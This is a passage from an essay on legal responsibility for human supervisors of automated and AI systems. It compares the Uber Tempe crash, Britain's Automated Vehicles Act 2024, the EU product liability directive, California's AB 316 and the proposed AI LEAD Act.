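In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues propose criteria for whether a role is fair to assign. The role should be clear, suit the context, not conflict with the person's other duties, and be achievable with the person's abilities and the support available. Vasquez's role was clear, but using the tablet could conflict with watching the road, and probably few people could do the job alone for a whole shift. Ryan and colleagues, who used the Tempe crash as one of their test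 cases, recommend mapping such responsibilities while a system is in development.

Htin would change the legal standard so that an organisation is negligent if it makes a person responsible for oversight without designing the job around what people can do. For instance, a judge using an AI sentencing system might have to enter their own reasoning before seeing its risk score. Employers would have to train people for the system's failures as well as its normal operation. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they showed they had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and users would both have to report failures, which would give courts better evidence of the probability of harm, the P in the Hand formula.

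This approach would move attention from the supervisor's last few seconds before a crash to decisions the company made months earlier. Its weakness is that a company can document a process without following it. On paper, Uber had a training course, a ban on phones, a disciplinary code and cameras in every car. A court would have to ask how often anyone watched the footage from those cameras.

### Whether the threat of blame keeps supervisors attentive

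The best argument for holding supervisors personally responsible is that it gives them a reason to pay attention. In the last few seconds before an accident, they may be the only people who can prevent it. A supervisor who knew that the company would take all the blame might watch less carefully.

Vasquez already had several reasons to watch the road. Uber classed using a phone at the wheel as a critical offence, punishable by dismissal. Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video, and anyone who kills a pedestrian while distracted risks a homicide charge. These penalties did not deter her, most likely because she did not expect to be caught or to crash. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice-chairman, attributed her behaviour to having made the same trip 73 times successfully.

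Uber had also weakened its threat to dismiss operators for using a phone by retraining nine of the 18 it caught instead of dismissing them. Severe punishment deters poorly when it is almost never imposed. The criminal charge was even more remote, since it came 29 months after the crash.

One failure doesn't show that holding operators responsible never works. Nobody knows how many of Uber's other operators kept their eyes on the road because they feared losing their jobs. But while the threat of punishment can discourage an operator from opening a video app, it can do little to stop their mind from wandering after hours of watching a car drive itself.

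Blaming only the supervisor also does little to influence the employer, who decides how many people to put in the car. Uber paid Herzberg's family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and cut about 300 jobs there, but these consequences came from the settlement, the governor and the publicity. The prosecution of Vasquez added little to them.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it still held operators personally responsible but made that responsibility easier to meet. Operators had to sign the phone policy individually and could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. Each car again carried two people. If the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a camera system immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor.

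## Laws that move responsibility away from the supervisor

On 3 September 2026 Uber began offering rides in London in cars driven by software from Wayve, a British AI company. A licensed safety driver sits at the wheel ready to intervene, according to the law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). Vasquez had the same job in Tempe. In 2024 Britain passed a law to shield people in the driver's seat from prosecution for what a self-driving car does, but it covers only people who don't have to watch the road, so it would not shield this safety driver.

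### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise cars that can travel autonomously, safely and legally in particular places and conditions. A car isn't travelling "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Such monitoring is a supervisor's main task, so a car that needs a supervisor can't qualify.

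When an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", someone who could control the car but isn't doing so. Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives that person immunity from offences arising from the way the car is driven. If the car runs a red light and kills someone, prosecutors can't normally charge the user-in-charge with dangerous driving.

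The user-in-charge must still hold a licence, stay sober and awake, and remain in the driving seat, but doesn't have to watch the road. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, explains that users may do other things on the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when the user is needed. Using a hand-held phone remains illegal. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking once the user has left the car. It also doesn't cover anyone who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

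A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must make sure that the car keeps meeting the standard. The government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the car's authorisation, even over a single traffic infraction. Prosecutors can charge the company if it misleads regulators about safety, but not with the driving offences a human driver could face. A death that would have put a careless driver on trial may therefore lead only to regulatory penalties.

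Regulations may also require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the government. That individual could become a new person to blame, but the Act requires their consent, and someone inside the company should be better able to check a safety claim than a driver is to check the software.

### When the car hands back control

When a car needs its user-in-charge to take over, it issues a "transition demand" that gives them a set time to do so. Once that time runs out, the user loses the immunity and is responsible for the driving, even if they never touched the wheel.

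Under the Act, the demand must be perceptible to anyone who might legally be using the car, including people with disabilities. The car must keep driving safely while it waits and give the user enough time to prepare and take control. If nobody responds, the car must deal with that safely. If an offence results because it doesn't, the user keeps the immunity.

That last condition is a large improvement on how Boeing certified MCAS, because British manufacturers will have to design for a person who doesn't respond at all.

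The Act also covers a car that hands back control too late. The user-in-charge is immune if the car's earlier driving caused the offence and the user then drove as well as a "careful and competent driver in the circumstances". Much depends on what a court counts as the circumstances, because someone who has been reading for an hour knows much less about the traffic than someone who has been driving. In the experiments on slow takeovers, participants made little allowance for drivers being unable to react in time, and jurors may do the same.

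The Act doesn't set the length of the transition period. The Department for Transport cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires at least ten seconds before the car stops itself. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 313 metres in that time. A newer draft UN regulation sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify the period in their safety case. Aviation's experience with the four-second assumption gives regulators good reason to demand measurements taken with ordinary, distracted users. In 2025 the department was still asking for evidence on how safely people can resume control.

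A user who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. The best evidence will be the car's records, which the manufacturer may hold. The Act allows regulations that make companies share data with public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but it doesn't mention drivers. But a user who blames the car for mishandling an unanswered demand only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

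### What is in force

Nobody in Britain has this immunity yet, because the sections that create it have not come into force. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft in June 2026 that sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. The trade body techUK expects a further consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year, according to its article *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Anthony Gold reports that the government plans to have the full set of regulations in late 2027.

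Some smaller parts of the UK's self-driving regime are taking effect. Since May 2026, operators have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a car to British users unless the government has approved it as able to drive itself. The marketing restriction will help supervisors a little, because drivers who know that a car needs watching are less likely to stop watching it.

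For now, the London safety driver may be in a worse position in a civil claim than the driver of an approved self-driving car. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer pay for an accident that an automated vehicle causes "when driving itself". Victims don't have to prove negligence, and the driver can claim as a victim too (HSF Kramer, *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, 2018). But a car that someone has to monitor is not legally driving itself, so Anthony Gold thinks this rule probably doesn't apply to supervised robotaxis, though the firm acknowledges that this is uncertain. A victim might then have to sue for negligence, and the obvious defendant would be the safety driver who failed to brake.

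Fully driverless services will create another kind of supervisor, staff in remote centres who may help a car identify an object or choose a path around it. The Department for Transport does not want these tasks to be safety-critical, and wants the automated system to keep final responsibility for the driving. It has asked how many cars one worker should support at once and whether to regulate these workers' hours. A limit on either would help them more than a general duty to support them.

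### The European rule on third parties

The European Union has approached the problem through compensation law. Its new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so the old rules will govern many accidents for years.

The directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that appeared only after the sale, unless it came from software updates under the manufacturer's control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

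Article 13 matters most for the moral crumple zone. Under it, the manufacturer remains just as liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage. A supervisor who missed the machine's error is usually a third party. The 1985 directive had this rule too, but victims could seldom use it without proving that a complicated product was defective.

The new directive makes it easier to prove that a product was defective. Once a victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The human oversight requirements in the EU AI Act might count as such safety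 requirements, in which case a court would presume that a medical AI was defective if nobody could realistically oversee it.

A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions. They can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

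These rules protect only individuals, not companies. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Someone who lost only a job or a loan because of an algorithm can't claim under it, and an employer can't use it to recover the cost of a ruined batch of milk. Victims can still bring other claims under national law, such as suing the supervisor for negligence, but most would have little reason to do so when a solvent manufacturer owes them full compensation.

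### One crash under both rules

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads the news on the car's screen. The software can't handle some roadworks and issues a transition demand, an alert telling the person to take over. The person doesn't respond. The car doesn't stop, and it hits a worker, whose losses come to 1 million euros (or pounds, in Britain).

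In Britain, once the Act is in force, the person keeps the immunity, because the car failed to deal safely with an unanswered demand. The insurer pays the worker £1 million and can try to recover it from the manufacturer. In an EU country, the worker can claim the full €1 million from the manufacturer. The results change with the facts:

| What happened | Britain: could the person be convicted over the driving? | EU: what the manufacturer owes the worker |
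|---|---|---|
| The car gave no demand before the crash | No | €1 million |
| The car gave a demand, nobody responded, and it drove on | No | €1 million |
| The car gave a demand, nobody responded, and it was stopping correctly when it hit the worker | Possibly | Nothing, unless the car had another defect |
| The car was a supervised one, and its supervisor was reading | Possibly | €1 million, if the car was defective |

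The main difference between the two laws, shown in the last row, is that the British protection does not apply if the person was supposed to be watching, while the European rule applies either way. The European rule, however, deals only with money.

Suppose an EU court finds the person in the second row 60 per cent at fault for ignoring the demand. Under several liability, as in Florida, the manufacturer would owe the worker only €400,000. Under the directive, the person's mistake doesn't reduce the worker's claim against the manufacturer, which owes the full €1 million. The manufacturer can then try to recover €600,000 from the person or their insurer if national law allows.

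The supervisor in the car gets much less protection if they are the one injured. The directive allows a court to reduce or cancel the manufacturer's liability because of the injured person's own fault. If the court found the supervisor 60 per cent at fault, a loss of €1 million could lead to a payment of €400,000 or nothing. The families of dead pilots can also have their compensation reduced or denied because of the pilot's fault.

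Blame can also return to the supervisor in a dispute over whether the product was defective. A manufacturer may argue that nobody could have foreseen such careless use, so the car was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. That argument is weak if the supervisor's mind wandered, because research on monitoring shows that such lapses are foreseeable, but it is much stronger if the driver was drunk.

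### The directive the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on proving someone's negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

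The directive might have hurt supervisors as well as helped them, because its presumption could have applied to a professional user who failed to monitor a system according to its instructions, as well as to a negligent developer. Without the directive, national courts will continue to decide such claims under their own rules.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

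Lawmakers acted before the problem had become common. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that there were no examples of anyone winning with this defence, but cited an attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

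The word "used" means that AB 316 applies to a doctor or engineer as well as to a developer. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, so the law doesn't make defendants liable for everything an AI does. Business groups feared the bill would exclude any evidence about an AI's behaviour, and the Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

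If a client sues a freelance engineer for approving an AI agent's command that destroyed the client's records, the engineer can't defend the case by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The engineer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the command's effect, or that the developer was mostly at fault. A good lawyer could probably use these arguments to present nearly everything that matters about the engineer's limited control, but an engineer without a lawyer might not know how.

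The more serious problem is that companies may still blame people. AB 316 prevents a developer sued under California law from blaming the harm on its AI's autonomy, but it doesn't prevent the developer from presenting evidence that the hospital or the supervising doctor was careless. The "blame leakage" experiment suggests that some jurors would accept this argument.

The committee defended the bill on the principle that "humans are responsible for the harms they cause", however autonomous their tools are. That principle is sensible for a company that chose to sell a product, but applying it to the last person who clicked "approve" comes close to the reasoning that Elish criticised.

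### A federal bill aimed at developers

The *AI LEAD Act* would give users the strongest protection, but it may never become law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let people sue the developer of an AI system for careless design or inadequate warnings. The developer would also be strictly liable for a dangerous defect, including one that causes harm through foreseeable misuse.

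The bill defines a "deployer" broadly enough to include an individual who uses an AI at work. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer who had done neither. If the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place, which could be a significant risk for a self-employed doctor using a start-up's product.

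The dismissal rule covers only lawsuits under the bill. A patient could presumably still bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows the bill in committee since the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it isn't passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Contracts that move the loss back

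A company that must pay a victim can often arrange for someone else to bear the cost. Suppose the developer of a medical AI owes an injured patient €1 million under the European directive. The directive forbids any contract term that would reduce what the patient receives, but it doesn't forbid a term in which the hospital promises to reimburse the developer. Under such a term, the patient still gets the money, but the hospital bears the cost and the developer has less reason to fix the product.

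Such terms aren't always unfair. A hospital that insists on using a system against the developer's advice should probably carry the risk. A large hospital group can also negotiate, unlike a small clinic that has to accept a standard contract. The directive also lets a small software company agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't try to recover damages from it for a defective component. This protects start-ups, but it means the people who wrote the faulty code don't pay for the harm.

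The AI LEAD Act would go further than the directive by banning contract terms that waive a deployer's rights or "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability. A court would have to decide whether a promise to reimburse the developer limits that liability or only changes who pays for it.

### Care and product design

The California committee also raised the standard objection to immunity, that people who can't be held liable have less reason to be careful. It was writing about civil immunity, but the point applies to criminal law too. In Britain the effect should be small, because nothing useful is lost if users-in-charge stop watching a road the law no longer requires them to watch. They must still be fit to drive, and can still be prosecuted if they ignore a demand to take control. The danger is that the government authorises a car that doesn't drive well enough, because nobody would be watching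 to catch its mistakes.

Manufacturers may respond to liability by holding back useful products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this argument about the Tesla verdict. A developer facing strict liability for every foreseeable misuse might well keep a helpful medical AI off the market. Under the European directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, which limits this risk.

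In Britain, manufacturers may have a stronger incentive to sell driver-assistance systems instead. A manufacturer that gets its car authorised as self-driving accepts responsibility for how it drives. If it sells much the same car with driver assistance, the driver has to supervise it and remains legally responsible. Some companies will prefer to do this unless customers will pay a good deal more for a car that lets them read while it drives itself. The marketing ban stops companies from calling a driver-assistance car self-driving, but it doesn't give the driver any immunity.

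### Charges and dismissals

Compensation rules can't stop a prosecutor from charging a supervisor. Uber's settlement didn't protect Vasquez from prosecution, and a manufacturer in an EU country could pay a victim in full while the supervisor stood trial for the same accident.

Of these laws, only the British Act deals with criminal charges, and it leaves supervisors out. Lawmakers could extend it to supervisors without giving them full immunity. For example, they could require courts to compare the defendant with a reasonable supervisor instead of an ordinary driver, as Vasquez's lawyers wanted, and specify that this reasonable supervisor had been monitoring for the same number of hours. Courts could still convict a supervisor who watched television at the wheel.

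Employers can still dismiss a supervisor after an accident, and professional bodies can discipline one. Britain plans to have independent inspectors investigate automated vehicle incidents without assigning blame, as its air accident investigators do. Their reports may give a dismissed safety driver better evidence about what the software did, but they will also describe the driver's failures.
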